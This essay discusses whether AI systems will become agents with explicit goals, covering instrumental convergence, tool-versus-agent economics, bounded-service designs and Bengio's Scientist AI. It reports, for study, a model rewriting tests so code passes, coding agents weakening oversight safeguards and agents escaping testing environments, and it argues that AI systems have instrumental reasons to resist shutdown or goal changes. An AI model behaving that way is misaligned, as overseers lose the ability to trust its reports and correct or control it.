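# Whether AI systems will be agents with explicit goals, and what that changes in AI alignment

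## What counts as an agent and what counts as an explicit goal

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence act as its developers and users intend. Much of its early theory assumed that an AI would be an agent with one definite goal behind everything it did. An agent, in this sense, is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards some end and adjusts to what happens along the way. The AI systems now in wide use, however, grew out of programs that predict text. Companies have since begun to deploy them as agents, and people give these agents goals in ordinary sentences, such as "find the bug in this program and fix it". Whether such systems resemble the agents of the older theory depends a good deal on what one means by "agent" and "goal", and people use both words loosely.

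### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The network consists of layers of simple computing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, and the weights, often billions of them, determine what the network does with any input. Nobody writes these numbers by hand, which is why Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a theory of where AI assistants get their character, describes the assistants as "grown", unlike normal software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred independent experts, describes the stages by which developers produce the weights.

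In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network receives the opening of a document and assigns probabilities to possible next words. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct word, so the penalty is large when *p* is close to zero and almost disappears as *p* approaches one. Weeks or months of this, over billions or trillions of examples, produce a "base model" that can continue almost any text plausibly. A base model has no particular task. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with five more questions, since documents of both kinds exist.

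Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers lay text out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model, as Anthropic explains, fills in the Assistant's turns. People then judge the replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts the weights to make the kinds of replies people prefer more likely. A further step, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses an automatic check instead of human judges. The model attempts a math problem or a coding task, the check marks the attempt, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a pass. Developers also train many models to write out a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps before the answer, which lets the models break a hard problem into easier ones.

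The word "reward" can mislead, because it refers to a number that an algorithm uses to change the weights. The model doesn't need to receive that number as input. Training on thousands of bug fixes produces a network that tends to fix bugs, but no step writes "fix bugs" into the network. This tendency is a trained disposition that exists only in the weights. The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly distinguishes the objective a designer selects for from the goals, if any, that the resulting system has. Evolution gave insects instincts that sustain elaborate colonies, without any insect needing to have the colony as its goal.

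### From predicting text to pursuing an end

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to match its data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give one category double weight. Suppose that 70 per cent of blurred photographs of a certain kind show cats. Under the −log *p* penalty, the classifier does best by giving "cat" a probability of 0.7, which is what the evidence supports. If errors on cats are penalised twice as heavily, the best answer rises to 1.4/(1.4 + 0.3), or about 0.82, and the classifier now leans towards "cat" for a reason unrelated to the photographs.

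By this test a base model, which only reproduces the distribution of human text, is not goal-directed. Post-training usually changes that, because it favours some replies for reasons other than how common they are in human writing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that writing a goal into the model's input can also do this, without further training. The model then produces roughly what a person with that goal would have written. The paper also holds that pursuing a goal requires a lasting record of that goal. When the goal comes from the input, the text itself can serve as the record.

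A chatbot and an agent can run on the same neural network and differ in the software around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The simplest chatbot replies to a message and waits for the next one. In a language-model agent, a program called a scaffold puts the user's request, the developer's instructions and any saved notes into the model's input. The model then produces text that may contain a command, such as opening a file or searching the web. The scaffold executes the command, adds the result to the input and runs the model again, repeating this until the task is finished or something stops it. Nobody has to approve each step, but a designer can require approval or can build a tool AI, which only returns information and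 leaves people to act on it.

There is no sharp boundary between agents and other systems. A chatbot that runs one web search before it answers has gone through the agent loop once. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post on the philosophy of agency, recommends asking how far it makes sense to treat a given system as an agent, instead of debating whether AI systems will "be agents". That seems right for present systems, whose independence varies with the scaffold and the permissions a user grants.

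### Three senses of "goal"

An explicit goal, or stated goal, is an objective in a form that people can read. When someone sets a thermostat to 65 degrees, the number on the dial is the explicit goal. For a language-model agent, the explicit goal consists of the user's request and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the request.

People also use "goal" to mean something inside a system that represents an outcome and guides its planning. A traveller who works out how to catch the last train has an internal goal of this kind. The thermostat doesn't, because a strip of metal bends as the room cools and closes a switch, and no part of the device compares ways of warming the room.

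An ascribed goal is a pattern that an observer reads into behaviour. For example, an observer can predict when the heating will come on by assuming that the thermostat "wants the room at 65", whatever its internal mechanism.

A small fault can make a thermostat's stated goal differ from the goal its behaviour suggests. If the maker printed the dial three degrees out, a thermostat set to 65 holds the room at 62, and an observer who had never seen the dial would say that its goal is 62. The thermostat still has no plan inside it. This confusion only makes the room a little less comfortable. With an AI agent, people who read the instructions, watch the behaviour or examine the network could each report a different goal, and each could be right in the sense they had in mind.

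The case for taking ascribed goals seriously goes back to *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), which considers how a person might predict a chess computer's moves. The method that works is to assume that the computer has certain information and aims to win, and then to work out the most rational move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Tracing the computer's physical states would be hopeless in practice, and the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict by following the program step by step. On this view, doubts about whether the machine "really" has desires are misplaced, because the prediction is the same either way.

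An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it is too permissive if it covers thermostats. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* answers that attributing a goal is informative when it unites episodes of behaviour that no single mechanism unites. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by many different sensations, and it is implausible that any single physiological mechanism unites just those episodes. "It wants food" therefore captures something that a mechanical description would miss. A thermostat's bending strip already explains everything it does, so talk of wanting adds nothing. Language-model agents look closer to the animal, because the same request can lead an agent to search, write code or ask a question, depending on what it finds.

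Even so, a system's behaviour usually fits more than one goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse in a maze, which may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. One run through the maze fits all three. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score reflects only how well some formal model fits the system. MacDermott (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, is more hopeful and uses Dennett's idea to measure how well one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it optimises a given goal. For alignment, the ambiguity matters because the important cases are those where similar goals lead to different behaviour, yet "help the user" and "make the user feel helped" predict nearly the same behaviour on an ordinary day.

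*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a language-model agent in all of these senses at once. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a marked square one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the square in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The system prompt explained what the key and door symbols meant, but the task was still to reach the marked square. The researchers conjecture that an association from training, where keys in games usually mean progress, competed with the instruction.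 An observer who saw only the behaviour might well have concluded that the agent had a mild preference for keys.

They also trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. This recovered a blurred map on which the agent and its target appeared in about the right places. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on this map, so some apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been competent attempts to reach it using an inaccurate map. The figure may overstate how often this happened, because in open space two of the four directions often lead towards the target, and a wrong move can fit a blurred map by luck.

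It is harder to tell whether the agent uses its inner map to choose its moves, because a network can contain information without using it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish a mechanism that stores a goal from the appearance of one. In a preliminary attempt, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the network's activity with activity from a grid where the target or the agent was in a different place. The agent's choices changed only when they did this across all layers at once. Editing single layers at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect, so it remains open whether the map causes the agent's choices. For this agent, then, the stated goal is certain, the ascribed goal is a reasonable approximation, and the internal goal is a hypothesis with some evidence behind it.

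### Why a goal might be dangerous

The classic worry in alignment concerns a very capable system whose internal goal is slightly wrong. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. He argues that very different final goals lead to many of the same instrumental ones. An agent has a reason to keep itself running, because it cannot work towards its goal if it no longer exists. It has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because the present goal would then probably go unmet. It also has a reason to acquire energy, material and computing power, which help with nearly any goal. None of this requires malice or a survival instinct. A superintelligent system whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have reason, in many situations,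 to acquire resources without limit and to remove people who might interfere. A system whose goal is close to what its designers wanted has the same reasons, and the more capable it is, the more it can act on them.

Ngo accepts that such reasons exist but doubts that every agent with a goal would act on them. In Ngo's view, the argument applies only to agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from power and resources, and which pursue power and resources even when the outcome is extreme. Ngo divides this kind of agency into six traits. The system understands that it is part of the world and affects it. It considers many possible plans, including long ones, and chooses among them by their outcomes. It takes into account effects that are distant in space and time. Its parts work together towards the plan it judges best, and it revises that plan when circumstances change.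 A system can have each trait to a different degree. For example, nobody expects a satellite navigator to seek power, although it chooses routes partly by their results when it steers drivers around congestion.

Bostrom had already considered whether a modest goal would be safe, and thought it might not be. An agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them, count them again, build better instruments to check the count, and so on indefinitely, because each check makes success slightly more certain. Bostrom states two assumptions that the example depends on. The agent must lose nothing that matters to it by using the extra resources, and it must be an expected-utility maximiser, which always takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average value.

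Ngo's view puts the second assumption in doubt. A person who wants a coffee could order ten to be surer that one arrives, but hardly anyone does, and the expense is only part of the reason. Most people are trying to get a coffee, not to maximize the probability of getting one, and they drop the idea if it starts to require something outlandish. An AI system trained on everyday requests might hold its goals in the same bounded way. The disagreement is therefore more about how hard an agent pushes to be certain of achieving its goal than about how large the goal is.

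Ngo does not find this reassuring, because the goals a system acquires on small training tasks could expand in scope, as human goals have. Humans evolved in small groups with short-term concerns, yet some people now plan centuries ahead or spend their lives trying to change the whole world. Developers also have a motive to encourage this expansion, because a system must pursue results years away to run a company.

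That leaves open whether AI systems will come to have lasting, large-scale goals that they pursue to extremes. If they do, even partly, another question is whether people should align the goal they write down, the dispositions that training has put into the weights, or both.

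## Why useful AI systems are turned into agents

Developers keep giving language models the ability to do things like send emails and spend money, even though a model that only answers questions is already useful and is easier to supervise. The best-known explanation is an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Its argument predates GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that showed how much a text predictor could do. The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for pressure on the people who build and buy AI systems. Gwern argues that agents are worth more money than tools and end up more intelligent.

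### What a human in the loop costs

People usually ask for advice because they want the result it helps them get. Google Maps is the standard example of a tool AI, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used it in an early proposal to build advanced AI as a tool too. Gwern points out that most drivers only want directions so that they can arrive, and would prefer not to drive at all. An investor likewise has little use for excellent advice about a share price that will change within a few microseconds, before they can act on it.

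YouTube made a change of this kind to its recommendations. An earlier system predicted which video a person would watch next. Its replacement used reinforcement learning to account for how each recommendation affected what the person watched afterwards. In 2019, the lead researcher on the new system called it the site's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years. The new system still only displayed videos, but it was closer to an agent because it chose them for their later effects.

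Speed gives companies another reason to remove people from a process. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a process becomes faster:

speed-up = 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Here *h* is the share of the original time that a person takes, and *s* is how many times faster everything else becomes. If the process used to take one hour, the person still takes *h* hours, while the rest shrinks from 1 − *h* hours to (1 − *h*)/*s* hours. However large *s* becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*.

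| Human share of the original time | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, faster software can at most double the firm's trading speed, and a competitor without an overseer will beat it. Firms therefore involve few people in trading decisions, which makes it hard for anyone to step in when the software goes wrong. Gwern is not surprised that this happened to Knight Capital, an American firm that lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012.

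The pressure to drop human checks also grows as the AI improves. Suppose a person's check takes up 10 per cent of the time needed for a task. Once the rest of the work is ten times faster, dropping the check would save 53 per cent of the remaining time, and once the rest is a hundred times faster, it would save 92 per cent. A company that at first considered the check a minor delay may come to see it as the main one.

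Supervising several agents at once lets a person reach the limit of 1/*h* sooner, but only a smaller *h* can raise that limit. If each task needs a tenth of an hour of someone's attention, that person can finish at most ten tasks an hour, however many agents are running. More than 10 per cent of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, already manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026).

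Keeping people in the loop can also lower the quality of the result. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, human errors as trivial as a slip of the mouse decided many games by around 2007, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. A person who can no longer judge the program's choices adds delay and mistakes, and loses skill by deferring to it, as drivers do when they rely on satellite navigation.

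The economic argument is strong, but it supports reducing human supervision more clearly than removing it. Amdahl's law accounts for time but not for the harm errors cause, and a slow check is worth keeping if it prevents a large enough loss. A company can also reduce *h* by having people approve only the risky steps. If approvals take 1 per cent of the original time, the work can still become up to a hundred times faster. Similarly, nobody at a trading firm approves each trade, but the programs can take only a narrow range of actions. Gwern accepts that regulation, or fear of rare disasters such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones, could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to remain.

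### Acting in order to learn

Gwern also argues that agents are better even at the jobs people give to tools, such as classifying and predicting. An agent can choose what to read, how long to compute and which test to run next, whereas a tool works with the data it receives.

A program that chooses its own experiments can need far fewer of them. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some unknown dose between 0 and 1,000 units. A program that learns from randomly picked doses needs about a thousand results to find the threshold to within one unit. A program that picks the doses can try 500 first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For an acceptable error ε, the number of results needed grows like 1/ε with random data and like log(1/ε) with chosen data. Few real problems are this simple. For experiments that compare several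 conditions, Gwern cites gains of 50 per cent or more over naive designs.

The Go program AlphaGo is a more realistic case. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself and became better than any human, partly because self-play led it into positions that the human games didn't contain. Go programs trained only on human games can fail badly against poor strategies that experts know to avoid, because the training data contains no examples of them.

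Gwern uses the word "action" very broadly, however. The list of useful actions includes attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input, and the automatic choice of training settings. These make a system more capable without giving it a goal in the outside world, and few people would worry about a program because it chose its own training examples. They show that making choices helps a system learn, but not whether it also needs the means to act in the outside world, such as access to someone's bank account.

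Another objection is that most of a language model's intelligence comes from predicting a fixed body of text. Pre-training used nearly all of the computation for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and post-training used very little. On this view, agents will be specialised additions to large models that are themselves closer to tools. This is compatible with much of what Gwern says. A coding agent gets its knowledge of programming from pre-training, but it can't learn from old text whether the program it has just written crashes on a particular computer, so it has to run the program.

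### Can an agent always do at least as well?

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that agents can match or beat tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always decline to act and simply report. Let *T* be the set of things a tool can do, *A* the larger set of things an agent can do, and *V* the value of the result to the user. The best option in a larger set can't be worse than the best option in a smaller set inside it, so

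max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*.

This is mathematically correct, but it compares the best available choices, which a real agent has to find. Gwern says that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time ahead of it for the benefits of experimenting to outweigh the losses. Suppose a tool's advice is worth 10 on every task. An agent that always acts gains 12 on 95 per cent of tasks and loses 100 on the rest, perhaps by deleting the wrong files. Its average is 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 100 = 6.4, well below the tool's 10. If it could recognise the dangerous tasks and only give advice on those, its average would be 11.9. The value of turning this tool into an agent therefore depends almost entirely on whether the agent can tell when not to act.

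The proof also uses the same *V* on both sides. An agent that pursues something slightly different from what the user values can do more damage when it has more options. For example, someone who asks for a program that passes its tests doesn't want the tests rewritten to fit the program. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts Anthropic's finding that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally did this. A tool could recommend the same shortcut, but a person would have a chance to see it before any tests were changed.

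### When the best advice is to build an agent

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion in *Tools want to become agents*. Someone asks a very capable tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources at hand, which include the AI itself. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan will be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and that the more capable the AI is, the better this plan becomes. The plan might not be this explicit. It could be a complicated scheme that has the same effect, or an arrangement under which people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

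A commenter objected that a tool can be told to do one finite thing and then stop. Armstrong answered that the plan a tool suggests before stopping could still be a plan for turning itself into an agent. That seems right, but the argument applies only to tools that search a very wide range of plans. Google Maps, for example, only compares routes, so it can't suggest that it be given control of the car. Armstrong agreed that the argument was certain only in a toy setting and that it was harder to say how far it applied to real systems.

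The post also moves too quickly from a plan scoring well to the tool being "motivated" to have people adopt it. A program can rank a plan first without doing anything to get it accepted. It would have a reason to conceal the plan's consequences only if it also had a preference about what happened after it answered. Armstrong partly recognises this, since he makes such deception depend on how people had programmed the tool's preferences. A more ordinary version of the argument works without such a preference. Someone who asks a chatbot how to keep up with hundreds of emails a day may well get the sensible suggestion to let software answer some, and may well accept it.

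These arguments show why people would want AI that gets things done. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that people will want the combination of person and AI to be directed at their goals, but the AI needn't be goal-directed on its own. For example, a person could decide each morning what an AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day. The pair might accomplish a great deal over ten years even though only the person had a ten-year goal. Shah doesn't claim that this would be safe, since a very powerful system could do serious harm in a day.

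Shah distinguishes an AI that pursues some outcome from one that pursues whatever its user currently wants. If the user drops one project for another and the AI switches too, the first project was never really the AI's goal. The AI would have no reason of its own to protect that project from the user, so it would lack some of the dangerous instrumental goals that Bostrom described. But the user's share of the decisions may shrink. Shah accepts that when an AI is much more intelligent than its user, it is probably best to delegate most or all decisions to it, and the AI could then look mostly goal-directed.

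Shah also grants that developers will probably build goal-directed systems by default, and that such systems can find solutions nobody has thought of, as AlphaGo did with a famous move against one of the world's best Go players. But training may not easily produce very long-term goals, because reinforcement learning usually works in episodes. A developer can't train an AI to be a chief executive by letting it run thousands of companies for years.

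### The record to December 2026

Companies have turned AI systems into agents, as Gwern expected. Experimenters were already running language models in loops by the time AutoGPT, an early and unreliable attempt, appeared in 2023. Large consumer products followed. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month, and opened them to those paying $20 on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts a user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta had released a rival, Muse, three weeks before Dots. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

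The commercial motive is explicit. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps (Bell, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, 2026). But account numbers overstate regular use. Around the start of October, a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

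Cost, which Amdahl's law doesn't account for, has held agents back. OpenAI first offered Dots only on its expensive plan because they use so much computing power, and widened access after making its models more efficient. Forlini reports OpenAI's estimate that GPT-6.2 Sol, one of its newer models, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

At work, the shift is faster but uneven. Johnston and colleagues, who are OpenAI employees and paid contractors, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, most rapidly outside software development. Axios reported in *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) that about a quarter of individual users in a small sample had delegated at least one task that an AI model estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours. Agents were still far from replacing chatbots.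 Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Asking to Doing* reports that fewer than 1 per cent of everyday consumers used tools like Codex, against 17 per cent inside companies and nearly everyone at OpenAI. These figures predate Muse and Dots, but they suggest that people adopt agents where an organisation has arranged its work around them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports success rates for the agents its researchers use. In October, agents finished unaided 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these numbers along with OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

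Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much such success rates could speed up work. Suppose that all tasks are equally long, that a success takes no human time, and that a person redoes every failed task from the beginning. If agents succeed 46 per cent of the time, people still do 54 per cent of the work, which limits the speed-up to about 1.9 times, compared with 1.3 in March. The real gain could be higher, because half-finished work is often useful, or lower, because people have to check the successes. The type of task matters even more. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, which allows a speed-up of nearly five times on the same assumptions. They succeeded only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, which allows 1.3 times.

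People still make much of the decisions about what agents do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that when OpenAI classified its agents' research work between January and August, it found plenty of implementation and experimentation but little high-level planning. Users of consumer products must also approve certain actions, such as purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). This arrangement is close to Shah's picture of a person and an AI system that are goal-directed as a pair, with the person supplying the goal.

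Some new products don't fit that picture well. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants, called Dots, that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and "find ways to help before you ask". A Dot can watch for suitable apartments for as long as the search lasts, which is longer than the single day in Shah's example. It can also notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's policy and start a refund request once the user agrees. The user didn't ask it to check television prices and may have given it only a broad permission to help, from which it worked out the particular task.

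Still, a user gave the Dot this role and can take it away. An agent would have a lasting goal of its own if it kept pursuing that goal after the user withdrew the task, or pursued it across otherwise unrelated tasks. Sales figures and success rates can't reveal a goal like that. Reports of agents breaking rules are more relevant evidence. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI report from October on two coding agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, and a lawsuit by California over at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments. But an agent might disable a safeguard because the safeguard blocked its assigned task, or because training had left the agent with a tendency to avoid oversight whatever the task. Telling these explanations apart would take experiments that change the task and keep the safeguard the same.

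## Whether AI could do the same work without being an agent

Market pressure explains why companies build agents, but it doesn't show that the most valuable work needs agents, or that an agent capable of such work must have open-ended goals, meaning goals it would pursue without any limit of time or scale. People often confuse these claims. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) says that early writing on AI risk assumed any superintelligent system would maximise something over the long term, and that readers had trouble questioning this assumption because writers rarely stated it. Shah argues that a program can be intelligent and still choose its actions without searching through the options and rating their consequences. He therefore wants researchers to look for designs that work this way and are efficient enough to compete.

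### Showing the plan to a person

Holden Karnofsky's tool AI, proposed in 2012, takes in a body of data *D* and a quantity *P* that someone wants to increase. It then looks for the action *a* with the best expected result:

*a*\* = arg max E[*P* | *a*, *D*]

An agent would now carry out *a*\*, but the tool shows it to a person, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, and the person decides what to do.

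The search is the same in both cases, so a badly chosen *P* produces the same bad plan. Suppose a hospital manager asks for the staff rota that minimises the average wait in the emergency department, but the average counts only patients who see a doctor. A rota that makes some people wait so long that they leave could score very well. A manager who reads the plan has a chance to notice this, which is the whole benefit of the design. That chance shrinks as plans get longer, because nobody reads a plan with ten thousand steps, and a summary may leave out the step that matters.

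Very little separates this tool from an agent. A programmer can add a line of code that executes the plan, and a busy manager can get the same effect by approving every plan. Some programs seem further from agency because they don't rank actions. A commenter on Shah's essay suggested logic systems, which only try to prove or disprove a statement from a database of facts. Shah agreed, but pointed out that someone could ask such a system which action would maximise a given function and then act on the answer. The resulting behaviour would be goal-directed.

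### Dividing the work among bounded services

Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal by the researcher Eric Drexler, replaces a single capable agent with many services, each of which takes a limited, defined task and returns a result within a set time. In Shah's sketch, one service spends an hour planning how to reach a goal. Another spends an hour carrying out the next step and leaves instructions for the service that runs next.

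A year of full-time work would take about 2,000 such hours. If developers train the second service only on what it achieves within its hour, training never rewards it for an action whose benefit comes in hour 300. The services still act, and each may be goal-directed while it runs. The year-long goal exists only in the plan they pass along, where people can read and change it.

Handing work over every hour loses information, however, which gives developers a reason to undo the division. They could probably get better results by training the planner and the executor together on whether the whole project succeeded. The reward would then cover the entire year, and the services would together amount to one long-term agent. Shah mentions a version in which the services maximise their total reward over all time, but rejects it because a slight error in the goal would again be dangerous.

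Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, raised a broader objection in the discussion under the essay: an alternative design has to be both safe and efficient, and competition may reshape it until it approximates a goal-directed agent anyway. Dai added that designs that rely on people also inherit human weaknesses, such as being open to manipulation. Shah answered that an agent's goal has to come from people too, and that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks. Shah's second point is weaker than it sounds, because a company that keeps all the profit from a risky agent, and would bear only a small part of the damage, can still gain by building it.

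### Predicting without a stake in the outcome

Scientist AI is the most fully worked-out alternative. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, proposed it with colleagues in 2025 and founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the means to affect the world, and a preference about what happens in it. Removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two.

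It centres on a network called the Predictor, which takes in some context *x* and a statement *y*, such as "this update will take the payment system offline", and returns a probability, *Q*(*y* | *x*). Training pushes this number towards the Bayesian posterior, an average over all the explanations of the data, weighted towards those that are simple and fit well. If two explanations are equally good and only one of them predicts harm, the probability of harm should be about 50 per cent. A network trained in the usual way might settle on either explanation and give a confident answer.

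The Predictor can't learn from raw text as a language model does, because it would learn to write like people who have goals. Its developers would first convert the text into records of who said what. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company's statement that its product is safe. The developers would record that the company said this on a certain date, and the Predictor would separately estimate whether the product is safe.

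Training must also ignore whatever happens as a result of the Predictor's answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition consequence invariance. Suppose that a published forecast can start a run on a bank. If the forecast is 5 per cent, depositors stay calm and the bank fails 5 per cent of the time. If it is 99 per cent, they panic and the bank fails 99 per cent of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average −log *p* penalty is 0.20 for the first and only 0.06 for the second, because its outcome is more certain. A system that kept learning from its score after publication would therefore learn to start bank runs. Consequence invariance rules out that feedback. Ordinary code outside the network chooses between the two forecasts by a written rule, such as preferring the one predicted to do less harm.

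That outside code, the scaffold, also does any acting. It might propose to install a software update, and then ask the Predictor for the probability of some specified harm *H* with the update and without it. The scaffold blocks the update if

logit *Q*(*H* | install) − logit *Q*(*H* | do nothing) ≥ α,

where logit *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and α is a threshold that people set. An update that raises the risk of a serious outage from 1 to 3 per cent increases the logit by 1.1, so a threshold of 1 would stop it. A rise from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent also adds 1.1, which means that the rule responds to how many times larger a small risk becomes and hardly at all to its size. The rule also assumes that doing nothing is the safe option. That is doubtful when the update closes a security hole, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

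The main result since 2025 is a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. Take untrained networks that score about equally well on the training objective, and let *R* be the largest share of dangerous ones in any such group. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

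If one network in a billion is dangerous (*R*) and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand (*C*), the risk is at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines of algebra, but the risk is low only if *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to miss the danger 100 times for each of them. If each miss had a 1 per cent chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 misses would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

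The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only as an illustration. It is probably misleading, because neural networks often repeat the same mistake. A single blind spot for a certain kind of flattery could cause all 10,000 misses, and the probability of them all happening would then be the probability that the network has the blind spot, perhaps 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly in practice, and that experiments could show that *R* is too large but couldn't by themselves prove that it is small enough.

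LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that this design doesn't require a trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, accuracy isn't enough to do the work, because someone or something has to think of the software update before the Predictor can assess it. Simple code is easy to audit, but it can't invent a good fix for an unfamiliar bug. A language-model agent could propose the fix, but then the Predictor would only be a check on an ordinary agent. The scaffold could also ask the Predictor what a skilled engineer would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that this loop would turn Scientist AI into an agent.

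Developers would also be tempted to train the Predictor on whether its suggestions worked, as they already do with coding agents. Bengio and colleagues say that this would bring back the pressure their design is meant to exclude. Their argument does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent built on top of the Predictor. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the approach an architectural bet that growing capability can go into explanation and prediction instead of open-ended agency.

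This approach has not yet been tested at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first monitor other companies' AI systems and block risky actions. The 2025 plan was to make an early guardrail by fine-tuning an existing leading model. Such a guardrail could be useful, but it would inherit that model's tendencies to imitate and seek approval, which the full design is meant to avoid. A guardrail also has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find ways around it. Building the full design would therefore require matching the leading models without the training methods their developers rely on.

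### Why long tasks may require something like wanting

All these designs have to deal with plans that go wrong. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that success at long, novel tasks goes together with "wanting" in a behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Soares makes no claim about what goes on inside such a system. People don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

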